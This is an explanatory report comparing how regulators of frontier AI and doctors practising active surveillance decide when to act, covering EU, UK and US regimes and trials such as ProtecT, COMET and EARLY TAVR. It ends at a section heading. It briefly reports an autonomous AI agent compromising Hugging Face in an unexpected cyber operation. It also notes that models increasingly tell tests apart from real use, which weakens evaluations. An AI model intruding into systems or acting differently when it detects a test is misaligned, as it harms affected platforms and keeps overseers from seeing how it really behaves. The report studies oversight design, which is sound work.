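# Escalation triggers for regulators who monitor frontier AI before acting

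## What it means to monitor first and act later

In a monitor-then-act regime, an authority watches a hazard and intervenes only once some condition holds. Bank supervisors and drug regulators work this way for part of what they oversee, as do doctors who monitor a slow-growing tumour instead of operating on it. Several governments now take this approach to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They fund institutes that test the models and collect information from the companies that build them, and they hold in reserve binding interventions, such as orders to add safeguards or withdraw a model.

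Waiting lets a regulator avoid a response that turns out to be unnecessary, but a needed response may come too late to help. That risk depends largely on choices the regulator makes long before any emergency: what it measures, at what reading it must act, how often it checks, and whether anyone has the power to take the required action.

### The evidence dilemma

The usual case for waiting is that nobody yet knows enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the danger.

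Early rules can fail because they use the wrong metric. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that early governance choices create lasting path dependence. They advise lawmakers to plan for changing a threshold's value and, if necessary, replacing the metric.

The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the drawback of delay. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,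 describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The incident fell well short of loss of control as the report defines it, but anyone relying on the report in July was using evidence about the hazard that was more than half a year old.

How serious the dilemma is depends on what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should look beyond observed harm to modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. On that view, a government can have good grounds to act before anyone is hurt. But these other kinds of evidence are imperfect too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and models have become more likely to distinguish a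 test from real use.

Setting a condition in advance means that the argument over how much evidence is enough happens before a particular model and a particular company's revenue depend on the answer. It does not improve the evidence itself.

### Two ways of waiting

Medicine has separate names for two kinds of waiting. Doctors use both for prostate cancer, which often grows slowly. Under watchful waiting, the doctor leaves the disease alone and treats symptoms if they appear, usually because the patient is so old or ill that trying to cure it would do more harm than good. Under active surveillance, the doctor still intends to cure the patient if the cancer progresses. The patient has regular blood tests, scans and repeat biopsies, and if these produce a finding agreed in advance, such as a higher tumour grade, the doctor offers surgery or radiotherapy while a cure is still possible.

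The number of tests does not determine which of these a patient is getting. A patient who has a scan every month is still, in effect, under watchful waiting if no result would change the treatment.

By that standard, most current AI policy looks more like watchful waiting, though with unusually good testing. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. No British statute attached a consequence to that result. The European Union comes closer to active surveillance because it has a numerical threshold for extra duties, backed by legal powers, though officials must still judge whether to go further.

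Monitoring AI before acting resembles watchful waiting in medicine only in structure. A doctor chooses watchful waiting after concluding that a cure is not worth the harm it would do to this patient. Governments that postpone AI laws have made no comparable finding, and some of their own ministers describe a growing danger. When the UK announced new defences against AI risks in October 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that failures or malicious use of increasingly autonomous systems could become far more serious (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

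### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that links a signal and a threshold to a response. The signal is the quantity or event that the authority watches, such as a test score, a bank's capital or an incident report. The threshold is the value at which a response is due. In practice, the rule also needs a check interval, which is the time between measurements, and a person or body with standing power, which is legal authority to intervene that exists before the trigger fires.

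The EU's AI Act contains a fairly complete example. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk". The signal is cumulative training computation, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the response is additional duties to assess and reduce risk. Companies must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model, but there is no timetable of checks. The Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision, which matters because computation is only a rough stand-in for capability. A more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model with less computation than the threshold, so Article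 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary.

Companies' own if-then commitments have the same form, except that the company usually controls every part of the rule. In these commitments, a company promises that once a model reaches a stated capability, it will have stated safeguards in place or hold back development.

A rule that lacks a threshold, a response or standing power tends to fail at the missing part. Without a threshold, people argue over whether each new reading is bad enough to act on. Without a set response, a bad reading doesn't trigger any action. Without standing power, the authority has to ask for cooperation. For example, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access...*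 (2026). The Commission's power to demand access began only that August.

### When action counts as late

"Too late" can mean that action came after the limit, the point beyond which intervention no longer works or works much less well. In AI, the publication of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, is an unusually sharp limit. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall them. An order to withhold the weights therefore loses almost all its value once they are published.

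A regulator can also act after avoidable harm has occurred but while intervention still works. This is what people usually mean when they say a regulator was late. It is hard to prove because it depends on what earlier action would have achieved. The EU's enforcement powers took effect within days of the news about Hugging Face, and no one knows whether a regulator that held them a year earlier would have prevented the intrusion.

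Finally, an authority can act well after the evidence justified it, even if no one suffers and the limit is still some way off. An authority that ignores a clear warning and gets lucky has acted late in this sense. To show that it acted late, a critic needs a standard for how much evidence was enough. If the authority never stated a threshold, the two sides can dispute the point indefinitely.

These failures do not always occur together. An authority may respond the day the first solid evidence arrives and find that the limit has already been passed. The threshold therefore has to be set short of the limit, with a safety margin large enough to cover measurement error and the whole response time, from when the signal crosses the threshold to when the response takes effect. That time includes the wait for the next check, which is nearly a full interval if the signal crosses the threshold the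 day after a check.

### Where frontier AI regulation stood in December 2026

The main regimes differ a good deal in how far they state what would make them escalate.

| Regime | Condition for escalating | Next step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None defined; ministers cite necessity and international agreement | A frontier AI statute | Ministers and Parliament |
| US: White House Accord | None | Possible laws or regulations | Not specified |
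| US: California's SB 53 | Capability thresholds that each large developer writes | Safeguards the developer has published | The developer; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
| EU: extra duties | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment and mitigation | Follows from the legal presumption |
| EU: intervention | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission |

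The United Kingdom has promised binding rules and then put them off. The Conservative government that left office in 2024 had said it would consider binding measures if certain circumstances arose, but had no short-term plans for them, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond). Labour's manifesto that year pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government's first King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

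Since then the government has given several accounts of what it is waiting for. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The same month ministers tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). By early December the government's position was to seek international agreement before a dedicated domestic law, using the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty of independent testing before release. Constantin reports that he did so because Britain could lose access to the most advanced models.

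Of these conditions, necessity is at least a judgement about the hazard, though no minister has defined it. International agreement and access to American models depend on what other governments and companies do, so a worse result on AISI's hacking test would not by itself bring about either. If those two are the real conditions, the UK's monitoring does not affect its decision to legislate, however good the monitoring is.

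Officials have some reason to fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a regulator. Britain would then have the power to respond but less of the information it needs to decide when to do so. But access that depends on goodwill is also fragile. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework, including missing risk thresholds, no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

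**The United States** relies at federal level mainly on the companies' word, although the administration had also turned to an executive order and export controls in June 2026. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

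- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The accord provides for a fair amount of monitoring, but it specifies no finding that would lead to a government response. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". On legislation, its text states only that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. The signing parties interpreted the accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated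 the job as done.

Binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and most of its response when a model crosses one, and the act gives no state official the power to hold that model back. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027.

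**The European Union** has the strongest powers of the four. Duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks to cybersecurity, fundamental rights and human control, among others, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can now demand information and access, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but this does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually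 Have?* explains.

Besides the computation threshold, the EU can rely on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, permits an alert when the panel has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of members, which means 31 votes on a full panel. *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU legislation, gives the AI Office two weeks from when the alert is complete to open measures or close it. A request for more information makes the alert incomplete again.

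An alert requires the AI Office to decide whether to act, but the Office can choose to do nothing. The conditions for acting are also loosest for the most severe measures. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no specific test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model beyond its general condition that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

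Leaving room for judgement is reasonable because no drafter can foresee every dangerous model, but it means that neither companies nor the public can tell beforehand what would lead to a withdrawal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and reserves its powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

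Dialogue also depends on regulators knowing that something has happened. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that regulators should not wait for a major incident, and that biological and loss-of-control risks deserve attention even without a visible "warning shot". By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test of the new rules. Article 93 does not specify how serious such an incident must be, or how long dialogue may last, before the Commission has to issue an order.

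## How often waiting ends in late treatment in medicine

A government that waits seldom finds out what would have happened if it had acted sooner. Doctors sometimes can, because they can run randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to early treatment or monitoring and compare the outcomes. If the monitored group does worse, waiting is the likely cause. These trials measure late treatment by the avoidable harm across a group. They can show that five more patients in a hundred came to harm, but they can't identify which patients early treatment would have spared.

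The evidence is strongest for prostate cancer and aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and it favours waiting far more for prostate cancer than for aortic stenosis. Trials in an early breast condition are recent. For rectal cancer, doctors rely mostly on registries and cohort studies, which follow monitored patients without a randomly chosen comparison group.

### Prostate cancer: more spread, similar deaths

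The longest comparison comes from ProtecT, a British trial that followed men for a median of 15 years (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023). Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed 2,664 of them with cancer that appeared confined to the prostate, and 1,643 of these men joined the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 545 to monitoring, 553 to surgery and 545 to radiotherapy.

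Staff measured the monitored men's PSA every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within 12 months, or any concern from the patient or the doctor, triggered a review, which could lead to further tests, to surgery or radiotherapy, or to more monitoring. The rule therefore specified a signal, a threshold and a check interval, but the only response it required was a review. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, staff told the men that their cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure.

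After 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 17 men in the monitored group (3.1%), 12 in the surgery group (2.2%) and 16 in the radiotherapy group (2.9%). The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with 4.7% after surgery and 5.0% after radiotherapy. Monitored men were also more likely to need long-term hormone therapy.

Whether these men were treated too late depends on which outcome counts. Waiting caused the cancer to spread in between four and five more men in every hundred. It had no detectable effect on deaths, though 45 deaths are too few to settle the matter. The results are compatible with anything from surgery cutting the risk of death from prostate cancer by two thirds to surgery raising it by more than a third. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra metastases at ten years to lead to extra deaths by year 15. That did not happen,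 and they think new drugs for advanced disease probably helped. If so, waiting turned out better than it might have because medicine improved in the meantime, which nobody could have relied on in 1999.

By the end of follow-up, 61% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy. That figure is a poor measure of how often the trigger was met, since many of the early switches happened without any evidence of progression, probably because the patient or the doctor was anxious. Another 24% were alive and had not received any treatment for their cancer.

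Some men's cancer was also more serious than it appeared when monitoring began. About 77% appeared to have low-risk disease, but newer classification methods put up to a third of the men at intermediate or high risk. Among the 488 men who had surgery within a year, 32% had a higher-grade tumour than their biopsy had indicated. Just over half of the 104 men whose cancer spread had started in the lowest grade group.

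But treatment also does harm. According to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*, surgery harmed continence and sexual function more than monitoring did over six years, and radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function. Anxiety and depression did not differ between the groups. A later analysis of the men's questionnaires, which Cancerworld describes, indicated that urinary and sexual problems may last for up to 12 years. Between years 7 and 12, some 18% to 24% of the surgery group used pads for urinary leakage, about twice the share in the monitoring group.

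Modern programmes monitor patients more closely than ProtecT did. In the Canary Prostate Active Surveillance Study (PASS), which runs at ten North American centres, doctors also repeat biopsies (tissue samples taken with a needle) on a fixed schedule. *Long-Term Outcomes in Patients Using Protocol-Directed Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (2024) covers 2,155 of its patients. Within ten years of diagnosis, biopsies had found a higher-grade tumour in 43% of the men, and 49% had received treatment. Only an estimated 1.4% had metastases or had died of the cancer.

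The biopsies may not explain the gap between that 1.4% and ProtecT's 9.4%, because nine in ten of the PASS men started with the lowest grade of tumour, the follow-up was shorter, and there was no early-treatment group. A comparison within PASS is more informative. The cancer returned within five years in 8% of men treated after a later biopsy, typically 4.6 years after diagnosis, and in 11% of those treated after their first follow-up biopsy, typically at 1.5 years. Waiting longer did not obviously reduce these men's chance of a cure, although a tumour that takes longer to show up may also grow more slowly.

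### How well PSA and biopsies work as triggers

A fast-rising PSA has been a poor trigger for intervention in practice, according to *Refined Analysis of Prostate-specific Antigen Kinetics to Predict Prostate Cancer Active Surveillance* (Cooperberg, Brooks and colleagues, 2018). Doctors in Toronto at first intervened mainly when a man's PSA doubled in under two years. That rule missed too many cancers that needed treatment, so they extended the threshold to three years. The new rule flagged too many men who did not need treatment, and the doctors now weigh PSA doubling time alongside other findings. In San Francisco, only one of the first 241 men met the three-year threshold. PASS dropped the same rule because so few men met it.

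HealthDay reports that researchers studying a group of patients at Johns Hopkins found no cut-off for PSA's doubling time or speed of rise that would catch most progression without also flagging many men whose cancer had not progressed.

PSA levels change for reasons other than cancer, and any two readings can differ by chance. Cooperberg and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the trend in 851 PASS patients. A slope estimated from all of a man's readings, using a statistical model that discounted random variation, predicted whether a biopsy would find worse disease, but the slope between his two latest readings did not. Readings every six months worked about as well as readings every three months.

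Biopsies sample the tumour directly, but a needle can miss the part that has changed. In *Exploring the relation of active surveillance schedules and prostate cancer mortality*, Yang, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2024) fitted a computer simulation to the rate at which doctors detected progression in PASS. The fit was best when each biopsy had a 50% chance of detecting progression that had already occurred.

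The effect of that miss rate on delay is easy to work out. Suppose doctors take biopsies every *T* years and each one detects existing progression with probability *s*. On average the cancer progresses midway between two biopsies, so *T*/2 years pass before the next one. Doctors then miss it (1 − *s*)/*s* times on average before they catch it, and each miss costs another *T* years:

average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*

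With *s* at 50%, the average delay is one and a half times the interval, and two thirds of it comes from misses. Yearly biopsies would therefore find progression 1.5 years late on average, and biopsies every three years would find it 4.5 years late. The simulation by Yang and colleagues gave 1.45 and 3.94 years. The second figure is lower than the formula's, probably because they counted only men whose progression doctors eventually detected, and some men die or leave the programme first.

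In the simulation, a man whose progression was detected two years late had about a 5.8% risk of dying from prostate cancer in the following ten years, and a four-year delay raised the risk to about 7.3%. Yang and colleagues could not identify a safe delay. Part of this result comes from the model's assumptions that treatment improves survival and that an early enough diagnosis can cure. ProtecT has not yet shown that treatment reduces deaths. Among all the simulated men under surveillance, about 1.7% died of the cancer within ten years, whether they had biopsies every year or every three years.

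Combining signals may work better than checking everyone more often. In *Projected Outcomes of Reduced-Biopsy Management of Grade Group 1 Prostate Cancer*, Zhao, Gulati and colleagues (2024) used PASS data to simulate 20,000 men over 12 years and count how often doctors would find a higher-grade tumour more than two years late.

| Rule for taking a biopsy | Biopsies saved | Men with a delay of over two years |
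|---|---|---|
| Every two years | – | 17% |
| PSA changes by at least 20% a year | 39% | 32% |
| The same PSA change, then a suspicious MRI scan | 52% | 34% |
| Predicted risk of a higher grade reaches 10% | 31% | 8% |

The last rule requires fewer biopsies and shortens delays because it shifts biopsies from men who are unlikely to have progressed to those who probably have. This result comes from a simulation built on the same cohort that supplied the risk estimates, so it may not hold as well for other patients.

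### An early breast condition: too soon to tell

In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells in the milk ducts of the breast have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Surgeons usually remove them, but about four in five cases will never become invasive or life-threatening, according to EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS*. Many women therefore have an operation they did not need.

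The main randomised comparison is COMET, an American trial of 957 women with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) that Hwang and colleagues published in 2024. Women in the monitoring group had breast imaging every six months, and surgery if invasive cancer appeared. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that after two years, 4.2% of them had invasive cancer in the affected breast, compared with 5.9% of the women assigned to standard care. This result met the trial's preset standard for showing that monitoring was not unacceptably worse.

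Two years is a short time for this disease. *COMETgazing* (Thorat, 2025) cites an earlier trial in which women had surgery but no further treatment. Of those who developed invasive cancer, half took at least 4.9 years to do so. Most of the cancers found in COMET so far were therefore probably already present, but undetected, when the women joined. Surgeons find such cancers when they operate, which raises the early count in the surgery group, while under monitoring the same cancers may stay hidden for years. Many women also did not follow their assignment, and only 264 of the 484 in the standard-care group had surgery. This makes the results of monitoring and surgery look more alike than they may be.

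The result of LORD, a Dutch trial comparing surveillance with surgery, depends heavily on whether the count of cancers starts before or after the first operation. Randomising patients proved unworkable after the first 73, so researchers let the rest choose, and about three quarters chose surveillance. EORTC reports that after roughly two years, 63 of the 1,060 women under surveillance (6%) had invasive cancer, against 33 of the 363 who had surgery (9%). Surgeons found 29 of those 33 cancers at the first operation, and excluding them lowers the surgery group's figure to 1%.

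Neither version is quite fair to both sides. In the surgery group, 8% of the women had a hidden cancer at the start. The same rate among the women under surveillance would mean about 85 hidden cancers, but doctors had found 63 invasive cancers of any kind. The rest might be found later or might never cause harm. The tumours found under surveillance averaged 9 millimetres, against 6 in the surgery group, and were no more aggressive.

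LORD also had its own trigger, a review planned after 60 invasive cancers to judge whether the trial could still show what it set out to show. The trial's abstract, reproduced by Audio Medica (2026), calls this review non-binding, but EORTC's account says the protocol required the trial to stop. HealthDay reports that the monitoring board advised the researchers to stop recruiting, even though the lead researcher, Jelle Wesseling, called the results reassuring. The researchers are still following the women already enrolled, and the main result is due only after ten years.

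Longer studies are less reassuring. In LORETTA, a trial of the drug tamoxifen without surgery, the interim estimate for invasive cancer at five years was 9.8%, above the 7% limit the researchers had set. In a study of 1,780 American women who had no surgery in the first six months, 6.5% developed invasive cancer in the same breast and 1.6% died of breast cancer over a median of about four and a half years, according to epocrates. That study included women at higher risk, whom the monitoring trials would have excluded.

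### Rectal cancer: frequent regrowth, mostly treatable

After chemotherapy and radiation, doctors sometimes can no longer find a rectal tumour on any scan or examination. Surgeons once removed the rectum anyway, and many patients then lived with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Under "watch and wait", doctors leave the rectum in place, examine it often and operate only if the tumour grows back.

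The first results came from Angelita Habr-Gama and colleagues in Brazil, who reported in 2004 that tumours grew back in only 2.8% of rectal cancer patients. But they had counted only people whose tumours had stayed away for a year. *Changes in surgical therapies for rectal cancer over the past 100 years* reports that the International Watch and Wait Database later gathered 880 patients from 47 centres in 15 countries, and that the tumour grew back within two years in 25.2% of them. Anyone who had planned a programme around the Brazilian figure would have expected about a ninth as many regrowths.

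Regrowth tends to appear early and where doctors can see it. In the database, 88% of regrowths appeared in the first two years, and 97% were in the bowel wall, where a camera can reach. *Watch-and-Wait strategy for locally advanced rectal cancer after neoadjuvant chemoradiotherapy* cites a median time to regrowth of nine months. It also puts the risk of regrowth at 5% or less after three years without a sign of the tumour, so doctors can then examine the patient less often.

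Most patients can still have effective treatment if their tumour grows back. *Watch-and-Wait as a Therapeutic Strategy in Rectal Cancer* describes an analysis by Dossa and colleagues of 23 studies with 867 patients. The tumour grew back in 15.7% of patients, and 95.4% of those had further treatment intended to cure them. Dossa and colleagues estimated that three in 1,000 patients under watch and wait would have a regrowth too advanced for such treatment. In the OPRA trial, 70% of patients who had surgery after regrowth were alive and free of disease five years later, compared with 71% of those who had surgery straight away.

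These figures leave out two possible harms of waiting. Only about half of the patients who needed an operation after regrowth kept their anal sphincter, though some of the others would have lost it in an immediate operation too. Patients with regrowth may also be more likely to develop metastases later, according to *Watch and Wait Approach for Rectal Cancer*. The tumour may have spread while doctors waited, or tumours that grow back may be inherently more likely to spread. Without a group randomly assigned to immediate surgery, nobody can separate the two explanations.

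### Aortic stenosis: the signal comes late

In severe aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart is so narrow that the heart strains to pump. Patients with breathlessness, fainting or chest pain need a new valve. Doctors usually examined patients without symptoms regularly and replaced the valve once symptoms appeared.

EARLY TAVR, which Généreux and colleagues published in 2024, is the largest trial of that practice. It enrolled 901 patients in the United States and Canada with severe stenosis but no symptoms. The trial randomly assigned 455 to prompt replacement of the valve through a catheter and 446 to surveillance. The main outcome was death, stroke or an unplanned hospital admission for a heart or circulatory problem. After a median follow-up of 3.8 years, 26.8% of the early-treatment group and 45.3% of the surveillance group had experienced at least one of these.

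Hospital admissions account for most of that gap. After early treatment, 20.9% of patients were admitted, versus 41.7% under surveillance. Strokes occurred in 4.2% versus 6.7%, and deaths in 8.4% versus 9.2%. Everyone knew which group they were in, and patients who know they still have a diseased valve may go to hospital sooner. That could explain some of the extra admissions, but probably not a doubling.

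Surveillance also spared few people the procedure. By the end of the study, 87% of them had a new valve, half of these within about 11 months of joining. Roughly two in five of those who had the valve replaced arrived with acute or advanced symptoms, so the signal to treat them was already part of the harm.

Three smaller trials point in broadly the same direction:

- In RECOVERY, a South Korean trial of 145 patients with very severe stenosis, 1% of the early-surgery group died from the operation or from heart disease, against 15% of those who waited.
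- In AVATAR, with 157 patients, 13 people in the early-surgery group died or had a heart attack, a stroke or an admission for heart failure, against 26 in the group that waited.
- In EVOLVED, researchers chose 224 patients who already had scarring in the heart muscle. Deaths and unplanned admissions for the valve disease came to 18% with early treatment and 23% with waiting, a difference small enough to be chance. Admissions alone fell from 17% to 6%.

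When Généreux and colleagues pooled the four trials, early replacement clearly reduced admissions and strokes. Fewer patients also died with early replacement (9.7% against 13.7%), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. RECOVERY's large difference in deaths may reflect its sicker patients, or chance in a small trial.

### The rates side by side

| Condition and evidence | Moved to treatment | Harm from delay | Harm avoided by waiting |
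|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer: ProtecT, 15 years | 61% | Metastases in 9.4%, against about 5% with early treatment; no clear difference in deaths | 39% had no surgery or radiotherapy; fewer lasting urinary and sexual problems |
| Prostate cancer: PASS, 10 years | 49% | Unknown, as there was no early-treatment group; metastases or cancer death in 1.4% | About half had no treatment |
| DCIS: COMET, 2 years | 17% had surgery | None visible yet; invasive cancer in 4.2%, against 5.9% with standard care | 83% had no surgery |
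| Rectal cancer: registry and pooled studies, mostly 2 years | About 24% | About 1% had a regrowth and no further curative treatment; effect on metastases unknown | About 75% had no regrowth and kept the rectum |
| Aortic stenosis: EARLY TAVR, 3.8 years | 87% | Admissions in 41.7%, against 20.9%; strokes in 6.7%, against 4.2%; similar deaths | 13% had no valve replacement |

The rectal figures for treatment and delay apply Dossa and colleagues' 95.4% to the database's 25.2% regrowth rate, so they are rough.

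When a patient has surgery after a biopsy finds a higher grade, the trigger has worked, so the share of patients who move to treatment is not a failure rate. But a high share does reduce the benefit of waiting, which comes mainly from people who never need treatment and from the years that others spend without its side effects. In aortic stenosis, nearly everyone needed a new valve within a few years and having it early did little extra damage, so waiting had little benefit. In prostate cancer, many men never needed treatment, and treatment often did lasting harm. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if it leads to a real increase in metastases, and patients who understand the figures may reasonably choose either waiting or immediate treatment.

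### What separates good results from bad

How fast a disease progresses matters only relative to how fast doctors can notice and respond. Doctors have a great deal of time with prostate cancer. In ProtecT, some men lived for 10 to 20 years after their cancer had spread. Rectal tumours come back within months, but examinations are frequent and surgery can follow soon after, so watch and wait still works reasonably well. But stenosis that has caused no trouble for years can put someone in hospital between two appointments.

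A signal also has to come before the damage. Specialists call this a leading signal, and they call one that appears only once harm is under way a lagging signal. A small regrowth in the bowel wall is a leading signal for the spread that could follow. Breathlessness in aortic stenosis is a lagging signal, because the heart is already struggling by then. Checking more often for a lagging signal helps less than finding an earlier one, and EVOLVED tried to find one by looking for scars in the heart muscle. Doctors who monitor a bulge in the aorta have an easier task, since they can measure its width before it bursts.

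Treatment must also still work after the signal appears. In rectal cancer it usually does, as the near-identical results in OPRA suggest. In aortic stenosis, a new valve works well even when it comes late, but it does not undo a stroke that has already happened. ProtecT is harder to classify because surgery or radiotherapy came too late to prevent some metastases, but drugs for advanced disease then kept many of those men alive.

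All of this depends on patients coming back. *Long-term outcomes of active surveillance for clinically localized prostate cancer* reports that 50 of the 329 men in HAROW, a study of surveillance in ordinary German practice, moved from active surveillance to watchful waiting over a median follow-up of 7.7 years. That can be a deliberate choice, but it can also happen because nobody arranged the next biopsy. Even in PASS, a research programme with a written schedule, Yang and colleagues had to assume that only 65% of planned biopsies took place. At that rate, biopsies planned every two years happen about every three years on average, and some of those miss cancer that has progressed. Other patients leave surveillance to have treatment, as some men in ProtecT did with no sign that their cancer had progressed.

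### Why no rate carries over to another field

The rate of late treatment varies widely even within one disease. *Active Surveillance in Low- and Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer* pools 29 studies covering 46,318 patients and finds that 54.2% were still untreated after ten years, but it gives an expected range of 31% to 76% for a new programme. Patients' age and risk level at diagnosis account for part of the variation. Among 23,655 Swedish men under surveillance, *Long-term Outcomes Among Men Undergoing Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer in Sweden* (Ventimiglia, Bill-Axelson and colleagues, 2022) found that those diagnosed before 60 with intermediate-risk disease had a high risk of dying from the cancer, while men over 65 with low-risk disease did much better.

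The rate of late treatment also depends on the monitoring protocol. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* cautions against applying ProtecT's figures to today's low-risk patients, because the trial relied mainly on PSA tests and did not use modern MRI. If the figures do not transfer directly even to today's prostate patients, they cannot be used to estimate how often intervention would come too late for banks or AI models.

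Regulators also lack several things that make the medical figures possible. A hospital sees thousands of similar tumours, and one late operation harms one patient, so an average rate is a sensible guide to policy. Developers release only a handful of new frontier models a year, each different from the last, and one late decision could affect a great many people at once. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas tumours do not behave differently because a biopsy is due. A company may also fight an order to withdraw its product, while a patient whose scan looks bad usually wants the treatment.

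A regulator who tests models once a year, with tests that catch a dangerous capability half the time, would learn of it on average 18 months after it appears, just as a doctor would with yearly biopsies. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the capability. If every test misses it for the same reason, repeating the tests does not help, and the regulator may not learn of the capability until someone uses it.

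## How often regulators who watch a hazard act late

No one has run trials, like those in medicine, that randomly assign regulators to act early or to wait. Most researchers instead start from a known failure, such as a drug that proved harmful or a species that died out, then look for the earliest warning and count the years until someone acted. This method measures how long a delay lasted, but it can't show what share of watched hazards regulators act on late, because it leaves out the warnings that came to nothing and the ones that regulators handled in time.

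Some studies avoid part of this problem by starting from a complete list, such as every drug a regulator approved in a decade, or by measuring delay against a legal deadline.

### Drugs: from first report to withdrawal

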